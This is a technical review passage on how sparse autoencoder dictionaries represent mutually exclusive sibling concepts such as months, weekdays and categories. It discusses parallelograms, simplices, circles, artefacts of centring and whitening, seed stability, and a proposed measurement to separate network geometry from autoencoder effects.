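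The missing measurement would need only a small sample. With twelve month latents in 768 dimensions, the average cosine over the 66 pairs would vary by only about 0.004 by chance. This is small enough to distinguish a perfect simplex, where the average is −0.09, from siblings that have a tenth of their squared length in a common component and are otherwise perpendicular, where it is about +0.1. The baseline would have to come from groups of unrelated latents that are active about as often, because a dictionary's directions may not average to zero.

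## Parallelograms, simplices and circles among sibling concepts

An average cosine measures how close siblings are but not what shape they form. Researchers have reported parallelograms, simplices and circles among the concepts of language models. Parallelograms and simplices can also be artifacts of the method of analysis, so the evidence for them depends heavily on the controls.

### The search for parallelograms

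Besides grouping latents into lobes, Li and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms, such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. If Vienna − Austria equals Bern − Switzerland, then Switzerland − Austria also equals Bern − Vienna. A parallelogram therefore means that two siblings in one family, here countries, differ from each other in the same way as two siblings in another, here capitals.

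Li and colleagues computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences with K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around common centres. Two differences in the same group have roughly the same length and direction, so their four endpoints form an approximate parallelogram. Scaling all differences to the same length first makes the method find trapezoids, which have only one pair of parallel sides.

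Applied to decoder directions, this search found mostly noise. Simple arithmetic suggests one reason. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so a relation with 100 examples would make up less than a millionth of them. Differences that share a latent also resemble each other whatever the latents represent. If *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular and have length 1, then

$$\cos(b-a,\;c-a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=0.5$$

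Each latent belongs to 16,383 pairs, so K-means could easily group differences that share a latent rather than a relation. Also, two exclusive sets produce parallelograms only among latents that represent combinations of their members, and a dictionary may not contain such latents.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations at an early layer, where many latents respond to a single token and have directions close to that token's activation vector. Using word pairs from an existing collection of relations, they found that most candidate quadruples were far from parallelograms there too. The largest component of the differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words in its quadruple, which distorts the parallelogram.

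They call such influences *distractor features* and removed them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). They grouped the differences by relation, such as country to capital, and LDA found the directions along which the groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. After projecting onto these directions, the groups were much tighter and the quadruples closer to parallelograms. This improvement was found in model activations. The only result for decoder directions is the noisy first search, although the paper's abstract presents the parallelograms as structure in autoencoder dictionaries.

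The projection could also have created the shapes, because LDA uses the relation labels. In *d* dimensions, up to *d* + 1 points in general position can be divided into groups at random, and some linear projection will still collapse each group to a single point. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so LDA could produce perfect clusters from up to 2,305 meaningless differences.

Shuffling the relation labels and fitting LDA again would show how much of the improvement comes from this flexibility. Fitting the projection on some word pairs and evaluating it on others would be a stricter test. A third control would pair countries with the wrong capitals. If Austria and Bern fit as well as Austria and Vienna, the projection has kept only the general offset between countries and capitals and lost what distinguishes the siblings. Li and colleagues report no shuffled control for the improved shapes.

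### Categories and their parents at the output layer

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from a theory of how a model chooses its next token. The probability of token *y* after text *x* is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

where λ(*x*) is the final activation vector and γ(*y*) is the token's *unembedding* vector. One can stretch all the unembedding vectors along some direction and shrink the activations to match without changing any probability. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the cosines between unembedding vectors, and one has to choose an inner product.

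Park and colleagues choose one that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by *whitening*:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This gives the vocabulary a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. In the whitened space, the vector for "animal" should have the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words. Adding it to the activation then makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "parrot". It must not change the odds between mammals and birds either, and Park and colleagues prove that this makes the child-minus-parent difference perpendicular to the parent:

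$$\ell_{\rm animal}\cdot(\ell_{\rm mammal}-\ell_{\rm animal})=0$$

So the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part, as in the shared-parent arrangement considered earlier for toy networks. Siblings should then have positive raw cosines unless their perpendicular parts are long and point away from each other.

The paper also proves that a category forms a simplex if its members are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any set of probabilities. But "simplex" here only means *K* points that don't fit into fewer than *K* − 1 dimensions. Three siblings form a triangle, but the theorem doesn't require equal lengths or angles, so siblings with pairwise cosines of 0.9 would satisfy it.

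### What the controls rule out

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words with a variant of LDA, then projected the remaining words onto it. The held-out words were close to 1, the predicted value for members on the scale used, and random words were close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0, so real categories do have a common component that extends to new words. Siblings had positive cosines in the original vectors but were nearly perpendicular in the shuffled ones. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

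The evidence for perpendicularity needs more care. Park and colleagues measured the cosine between the child-minus-parent difference and the parent under several conditions:

| Unembedding vectors | Parent | Words used | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | All | Near 0 |
| Original | Random | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True | All | Near 0 |
| Original | True | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
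| Shuffled | True | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

The random parents were bound to fail, because subtracting an unrelated, perpendicular vector of the same length leaves a difference whose cosine with that vector is −0.71. This control shows that a child's vector has a component along its true parent's vector, but that would be true of any nested word lists, since the parent's words include all the child's words.

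The third row shows the effect of nesting alone. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent has *n* words, its squared length is 1/*n*. Its dot product with any child is also 1/*n*, so the child-minus-parent difference is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean.

Taking separate samples breaks the nesting, because some of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. In the same simplified model, the expected cosine becomes −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.14 for a child with a fifth of them. These values are close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors. The cosine for the original vectors stayed near 0, as expected if different samples of animal words give nearly the same "animal" vector.

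This is good evidence for a shared parent component. It is weaker evidence that the rest of each child is perpendicular to it, because the estimation method searches for a direction along which a category's words have similar projections. The result also depends on whitening, since the cosines were not close to 0 with the ordinary inner product. Studies of decoder directions normally use the ordinary inner product and mostly concern internal layers, where the whitening method doesn't apply.

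### Nonsense categories form simplices too

As mentioned earlier, subtracting the mean from unrelated vectors is enough to produce a regular simplex. To see why, take *K* perpendicular vectors of length 1. After subtracting their mean, each has a squared length of 1 − 1/*K* and each pair has a dot product of −1/*K*, so

$$\cos=\frac{-1/K}{1-1/K}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If a vocabulary has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening it generally makes all the token vectors equally long and equally far apart, regardless of what the model has learned.

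*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this using Park and colleagues' code and five invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The nonsense categories produced simplices and perpendicular relations much like those of the animal categories. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports the same shapes for animal categories when random numbers replace the trained unembedding vectors.

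Golechha and colleagues explain the result with six tokens in six dimensions. They label three tokens "bleggs", divide the bleggs into three kinds, and find that the invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem. Their example represents "blegg" by the sum of its three token vectors, but the parent–child relation holds only for the average. Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its tokens perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only ±0.022, so invented hierarchies should still nearly satisfy the theorem.

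In the comments on the first post, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper, which had added the random parents, the shuffled vectors and the separate samples. These controls answer the objection for the shared parent component, because shuffled words do not reproduce it, but not for the simplices. On the simplices, Park said that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, and that word vectors should in theory gather at the corners of the simplex but are somewhat scattered in practice.

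The size of a simplex may be more informative than its shape. One commenter repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is what one would expect if only the animals share a component. The average of *n* vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of *c* has a squared length of

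$$c+\frac{1-c}{n}$$

The average of the unit vectors for 100 unrelated words has a length of 0.10. If the vectors have cosines of just 0.1 with one another, the length rises to 0.33.

Regular simplices in trained networks may not always be artefacts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier theory of *neural collapse*, in which the categories of a classification network converge to the corners of a simplex at its final layer. But finding a simplex after centring doesn't show that neural collapse has occurred. Departures from a regular simplex can be better evidence of learned structure. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the inner product of Park and colleagues to languages and finds a simplex-like arrangement of the Germanic ones, approximately perpendicular to a direction for the whole family. The distances between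 languages also reflect how similar they are. Centring perpendicular vectors of equal length could not have produced this variation, because it leaves every pair equally far apart.

### An autoencoder with parents built in

If a child concept is its parent plus an individual part, an autoencoder could represent the two separately. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built one that does. Its upper level is a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents per token. Each upper latent also has a small autoencoder of its own, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when the upper latent is active. The reconstruction is

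$$\hat x=\sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}}\big(z_j\,d_j+U_j\,s_j\big)$$

Here $z_j d_j$ is the parent's contribution. The vector $s_j$ comes from the single most active child in the small subspace, and the matrix $U_j$ maps it back to the full space. A child can't be active without its parent, and two children of the same parent can't be active together.

This design removes an incentive for absorption, because a child does not displace any other latent. An extra loss term also rewards the upper latents for reconstructing the input without their children.

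Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed them better than ordinary TopK autoencoders with as many latents as it had parent latents. With 64 children per parent, it matched an ordinary autoencoder that needed about four times as much computation. Some of this gain comes from having up to 64 active directions per token instead of 32. Absorption was lower on the first-letter test and rose more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

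Another test compared the eight most active latents on the last token of a sentence with the eight most active on the last token of its translation. The number of latents that appeared in only one of the two sets, out of a possible 16, fell from 9.8 to 8.4 for English and French. It also fell for the other five language pairs, which suggests that the dictionary contained fewer duplicate latents for different languages.

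The autoencoder's design lets only one child of a parent be active at a time, but the children aren't always sibling concepts. One parent, for question words, has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are true siblings. Another, for airports, has children for US airports, the token "airport" and the size of an airport, which could all apply to the same text.

The design also restricts the cosines between children. Sixteen perpendicular directions, or a simplex of sixteen, cannot fit into four dimensions. For *K* directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

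$$\frac{K/m-1}{K-1}$$

With 16 children in four dimensions, this is 0.2, so a typical cosine must be at least about 0.45 in magnitude. With 64 children in eight dimensions, it must be at least 0.33. Large positive and negative cosines among these children would therefore be weak evidence of how the language model arranges the concepts.

### Weekdays and other ordered siblings

Days of the week are mutually exclusive, but they also have a cyclic order, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange them in a circle. Months also form a circle, both in language models and in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues.

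Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study circles and other curves in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They call such low-dimensional shapes *manifolds*. A principal component analysis of activations from 420 prompts, each combining a time with a day of the week, showed a circle. When they moved the activation step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly, so the model's predictions depend on position along the circle.

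Centring can't explain a circle in calendar order. The average centred cosine is the same as in a simplex, but the individual cosines depend on how far apart the days are. Suppose seven decoder directions point to seven evenly spaced days. The table gives their cosines for three cases: a circle alone, a circle plus a shared "weekday" part as long as the radius, and a circle plus a separate part of that length for each day.

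| Days apart | Circle alone | With a shared part, raw | With individual parts, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average | −0.17 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

In a regular simplex of seven items, all the centred cosines would be −0.17. The order is also a strong test, because seven items have 360 possible orders around a circle and twelve months have about 20 million, counting each order and its reverse as the same.

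An autoencoder can represent a circle in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish *capture*, where a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve together, from *tiling*, where different latents cover different stretches of it. Since latents can't subtract, capturing a circle centred on the decoder's bias takes at least three latents, for example 120° apart, with two active at most points. In the purest form of tiling, only one latent is active at each point. If the points are spread evenly, its best direction is the middle of its stretch, and the cosine between neighbours depends only on the number of latents:

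| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Share of the squared radius missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 18% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 6.4% |
| 12 | 0.87 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.6% |

Every row describes the same circle in the network, but the cosine between neighbouring latents rises from negative to strongly positive as the dictionary uses more latents. For a concept that varies continuously, such as time of day, this cosine therefore reflects how finely the dictionary divides the curve. Weekday names limit this effect because there are only seven, but a dictionary could still have several latents for each day. A component shared by all the latents would raise all the cosines in the table.

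In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. Many overlapping latents cover the same curve. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and reconstructed each curve from a growing number of latents. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Individual latents still specialised. On the weekday circle, different latents were most active near different days. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that depended on the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

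The outcome also depends on the sparsity setting. In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold when fewer were active, and the dictionaries became diluted when many more were active.

Bhalla and colleagues then checked whether decoder cosines can identify latents that belong to the same curve. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and compared all the pairs. The cosines did not separate the three groups. This is compatible with the table for seven days, because three latents on the circle need not be neighbours, so their cosines could be positive, negative or close to zero. The test shows that cosines can fail to identify such latents, but nine latents are too few to estimate how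 often this happens.

Measures of joint activity worked better. One successful approach was to fit a pairwise Ising model, which describes which latents are on or off together. It gives each pair of latents a coupling that accounts for how often each is active and for the influence of the other latents. Latents that jointly capture a curve have positive couplings, while latents that cover separate stretches of it have strongly negative ones. Two rare latents are almost never active together anyway, so estimating a negative coupling between rare siblings would take text in which their family appears often.

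## How far decoder geometry reveals the model's own arrangement

Researchers study decoder directions mainly to learn about the network, but nearly every pattern among sibling latents could also come from the autoencoder or the analysis. The table lists each pattern with its explanations from earlier sections.

| Pattern among siblings | Source in the network | Source in the autoencoder | Source in the analysis |
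|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cosines | Exclusive features that share too few dimensions; one variable with two ends | Two latents on either side of the decoder's bias; mixing at low L0 | Subtracting the group mean; selecting pairs because they are opposite |
| Positive cosines | Shared parent content; shared passages; similar effects on the output | Absorption; many latents along one curve | Selecting pairs for high cosines; ignoring signs when matching latents to features |
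| Simplex after centring | Evenly spaced individual parts | Training on text where the family is always active | Centring any perpendicular vectors of equal length |
| Parallelograms | Two attributes whose contributions add up | Latents for combinations of attributes | A projection fitted to the relation labels |

The cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, as the effect of whitening showed. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the dot product of two decoder directions with $d_i^{\top} S d_j$, where $S$ is a matrix, and uses the result to judge whether they are nearly perpendicular. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but if $S$ weights the first coordinate four times as heavily as the second, their cosine is 0.6.

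Finding out where a pattern comes from requires changing the autoencoder while keeping the network fixed. The simplest change is to retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the initial weights differed. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

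Only 42% of latents were shared between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B and autoencoders with 131,072 latents. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Some of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its alignment with its partner in the other dictionary is only 0.10. A family of siblings could therefore be complete in one dictionary and missing members in another.

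Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a latent as present in another dictionary if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in that dictionary. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

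Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
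| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share in the main TopK setting, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The L1 autoencoder is the most reproducible across seeds, but the L1 penalty also encourages absorption. Every seed is trained with the same penalty, so absorption could raise the same cosine in every dictionary. Agreement between seeds therefore rules out accidents of initialisation but not systematic effects of the training objective.

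The stability of latents helps address the concern that dictionaries mostly describe the text. Like Bricken and colleagues before them, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a transformer with random weights, in this case GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. Recurring directions therefore seem to depend on what the network has learned.

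### Whether a group keeps its shape

Individual latents can recur while the angles between them change. The threshold of 0.7 allows a direction to move by up to 46°. Suppose that each sibling's direction in the second dictionary has a cosine of 0.7 with its direction in the first, and that the rest of it is unrelated to anything else. A cosine of *c* between two siblings then becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times c = 0.49\,c$$

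so siblings at 0.5 in one dictionary would be at about 0.25 in the other, even though both latents count as recurring.

The angles within a group of latents can also recur across seeds when the latents themselves do not. For example, three latents 120° apart can cover a circle, and another seed might place them 60° further round. Each latent then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none of the three recurs, but the cosines within the group are −0.5 in both dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues expect this kind of instability wherever a concept lies on a curve, because several sets of latents can describe the same curve equally well.

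Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary's unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than its stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was 59% to 65% of the total, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main directions of this subspace in one dictionary also described the unstable latents of other dictionaries well, so some structure is shared across dictionaries.

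This does not show that sibling geometry is preserved. The subspace belongs to all the unstable latents together. A random vector would also have about three-fifths of its squared length in a subspace with three-fifths of the dimensions. Even if two dictionaries shared exactly the same subspace, their latents could be arranged differently within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, summing eight features for each input. The 80 features outside the plane recurred in almost every dictionary, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The latents that replaced the missing features still overlapped more between seeds than would be expected by chance.

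Mutually exclusive siblings should be easier to recover. When eight of the 100 features are active, an average of 1.6 of them are from the plane, and many pairs of directions can produce the same sum. An exclusive sibling is the only member of its family active on a given input, so the activation points along its direction after the other features are subtracted. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the original features by clustering the inputs on which only one unstable latent was active.

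### What each encoder can pick out

Changing the type of autoencoder has a more systematic effect than changing the seed. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each encoder can isolate only concepts arranged in a particular way. They describe an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. For a ReLU encoder, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, and for TopK, only those with at most *k* nonzero entries.

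The allowed set determines the shape of the region where a latent is active. With ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept surrounded by others, like the labradors in the earlier example, cannot have a latent of its own. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, which makes the regions wedges that spread out from a point, so concepts have to differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

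In one test, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, some closer to the origin than others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. In another test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the number of dimensions it occupied.

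Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, so the argument applies directly to siblings. Suppose a network stores "cold", "warm" and "hot" at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. No flat boundary separates "warm" from both others, so a ReLU autoencoder cannot give it its own latent along that line. The dictionary would contain two opposite latents, although the network distinguishes three siblings.

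The restriction to flat boundaries should matter less for most families in a language model. If the average activations of the twelve months span eleven dimensions, a flat boundary can separate each month's average from the rest. Inner clusters are common in the two-dimensional test, but in thousands of dimensions a sibling is an inner cluster only if it lies among the others in every direction. Ordered families such as temperatures are more likely to be exceptions.

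Hindupur and colleagues also propose an autoencoder called SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the input is to a set of learned points. In the plane, it scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Because its activations always sum to 1, adding the same vector to every decoder vector and subtracting it from the bias leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Unless a limit on their lengths fixes the decoder vectors in place, their raw cosines are therefore arbitrary, and only the differences between the vectors carry information.

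### The cost of forcing latents apart

If a dictionary works equally well with very different cosines, the data do little to determine those cosines. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, came close to testing this. They took an existing TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions:

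$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|x\|}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13, so that all information had to pass through it, froze the decoder, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematical word problems.

Raising the penalty reduced the overlap without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A language model matched explanations of latents to the right text about equally well at every penalty, 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Miller and colleagues also found that the latents they examined kept their meanings, and they take this as evidence that the penalty changed the geometry but not the concepts.

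Less overlap made sibling latents easier to exchange. Miller and colleagues identified latents for 12 male first names and chose 30 problems about men. Whenever the latent for the name in the problem became active, they switched it off and inserted the latent for another name. The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one. Solutions also stayed slightly closer to the original wording with the strongest penalty than with none, but the two intermediate penalties made them diverge more.

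The small drop in performance does not show that the original network leaves sibling geometry undetermined, because the network was allowed to adapt to the new dictionary. The overlap measure is also an average over random sets of 1,024 active latents, in which siblings are rare. The penalty used a random 1,024 latents at each step, so it included any given pair of name latents only about once in 4,096 steps. It is therefore unclear how far the name latents moved apart.

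A version with a frozen language model would be more informative. If breeds overlap only because their latents have absorbed "dog", a dictionary can make them perpendicular by using a separate latent for "dog", which adds one active latent. If the breeds' individual parts overlap as well, perpendicular latents would have to reconstruct them with more error or with still more latents. Measuring the added error and the number of extra active latents would help to show where the overlap came from.

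Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise high cosines while training the autoencoder, to reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) objects that a uniform penalty can destroy rare latents too early, and scales its own penalty by how strongly latents are active. The objection matters here because most sibling latents are rare. Low cosines in a dictionary trained with such a penalty are not evidence about the network, since the penalty itself lowers cosines.

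### Cosines that fall as dictionaries grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a way to distinguish the network's directions from the dictionary's. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atoms". They prove that, under some conditions on the data and with the right L0, larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. Directions that belong to the network should therefore persist as the dictionary grows, while mixtures of atoms should split.

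One study used TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

Peng and colleagues also measured cosines within a family. They selected latents by how well each one's activity identified texts with particular opening letters, such as "ab" or "ap", without using the cosines between them. These latents are siblings because a text can begin with only one two-letter combination. The median cosine over 231 pairs was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072.

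Both cases used the same embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. Peng and colleagues attribute the positive cosines to "molecules", directions that combine a parent with a child. In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, the direction for "ab" contained 0.36 of the direction for "a", and the one for "ap" contained 0.34. That shared part alone would add 0.36 × 0.34, or about 0.12, to their cosine.

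The wider dictionary also had 128 active latents per text instead of 64, so width may not be the cause. Peng and colleagues report that the parent latent for "a" first got worse and then recovered as dictionaries grew, but that this pattern disappeared when the small dictionaries had as many active latents as the largest. Absorption rose with both sparsity and width in *A is for Absorption*, so the greater width might have raised the cosines instead if the number of active latents had stayed at 64.

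Even under this theory, a dictionary does not fully determine the cosines between siblings. If a child with direction *r* is active only when its parent with direction *p* is, and their strengths are *b* and *a*, then for any positive *s*

$$a\,p+b\,r=(a+s b)\,p+b\,(r-s p)$$

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, so TopK training does not favor either version. If the children's own directions are perpendicular to each other and to *p*, the rewritten directions share a component of size *s* along *p*. As with the mixed latents of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, their cosine is then $s^2/(1+s^2)$, or 0.2 for *s* = 0.5. Removing the component along *p* from each child's direction gives *r* in both versions, so cosines measured afterwards do not depend on *s*.

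### A measurement that could decide

A decisive study would start from families that someone has labelled without looking at the dictionary, such as months, countries, first names and breeds. For each sibling, it would choose the latent whose activity best identifies that sibling in labelled text, then confirm on new text that no two of these latents are active on the same token. The new text would need to mention the family often. Among 10,000 tokens that each name one of twelve equally frequent months, two independent latents, each active on a twelfth of the tokens, would both be active about 69 times, so finding no overlap would be evidence that the latents exclude one another. In ordinary text, members of the family are rare enough that even independent latents might never overlap.

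The comparison with the network would use class means, which are the average activations on "January", "February" and so on, in the same set of sentences with only the month changed. Class means always include the parent's content, while a dictionary may put that content in a separate latent. The raw cosines between class means can therefore differ from those between decoder directions even when the dictionary is faithful, so a fair comparison removes the parent's direction from both sets before computing cosines.

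That direction has to come from outside the siblings. Estimating it from six months and testing the other six would not show whether the individual parts are perpendicular or form a simplex if those parts are as long as the parent's part, because the remaining cosines would be 0.125 in the first case and 0.122 in the second. Phrases such as "that month", which imply the parent without naming a child, would give a more independent estimate, though an imperfect one, because the phrases have features of their own.

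The study would report raw cosines, centred cosines and cosines without the parent. For comparison, it would report the same measures for groups of unrelated latents, matched in size and in how often the latents are active. It would repeat the measurements over several seeds, widths and values of L0, and compare the whole table of cosines within a family instead of counting which latents recur. The public Gemma Scope autoencoders could not supply the different seeds because, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team, all of them started from the same one.

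Interventions would then show whether the network uses the geometry. Replacing the January latent with the February latent cannot test for shared content, because it changes the activation by a multiple of $d_{\rm Feb}-d_{\rm Jan}$, in which any shared part cancels. Switching off the January latent without replacing it avoids this cancellation. If the January direction includes the parent, switching it off should worsen predictions that depend on the word being a month. Otherwise, the model should still treat the word as a month, but no longer as January in particular. The language model would have to stay unchanged, unlike in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

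| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Without the parent, cosines are negative in both class means and decoder directions, at every width and L0 | The network stores siblings apart, as toy models predict |
| Cosines are negative only in decoder directions, and shrink as L0 or width increases | The autoencoder is mixing siblings |
| Raw decoder cosines are positive but fall towards zero as L0 increases, and are near zero without the parent | Child latents have absorbed the parent, and the network's individual parts are nearly perpendicular |
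| Cosines stay positive without the parent, in both class means and decoder directions | The network stores siblings close together for some further reason, such as shared passages or similar effects on the output |
| Class means have a stable geometry, but decoder cosines change with the seed | The dictionary divides up the family's subspace arbitrarily |
| Siblings do not differ from unrelated latents on any measure | Exclusion has little effect on the geometry |

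The results could differ between families. Decoder directions for neighbouring months might keep positive cosines because the months form a circle, while those for first names, which have no natural order, might be perpendicular. Comparing families that are equally exclusive but differ in how often their members share a passage would show how much of the geometry is due to exclusion.
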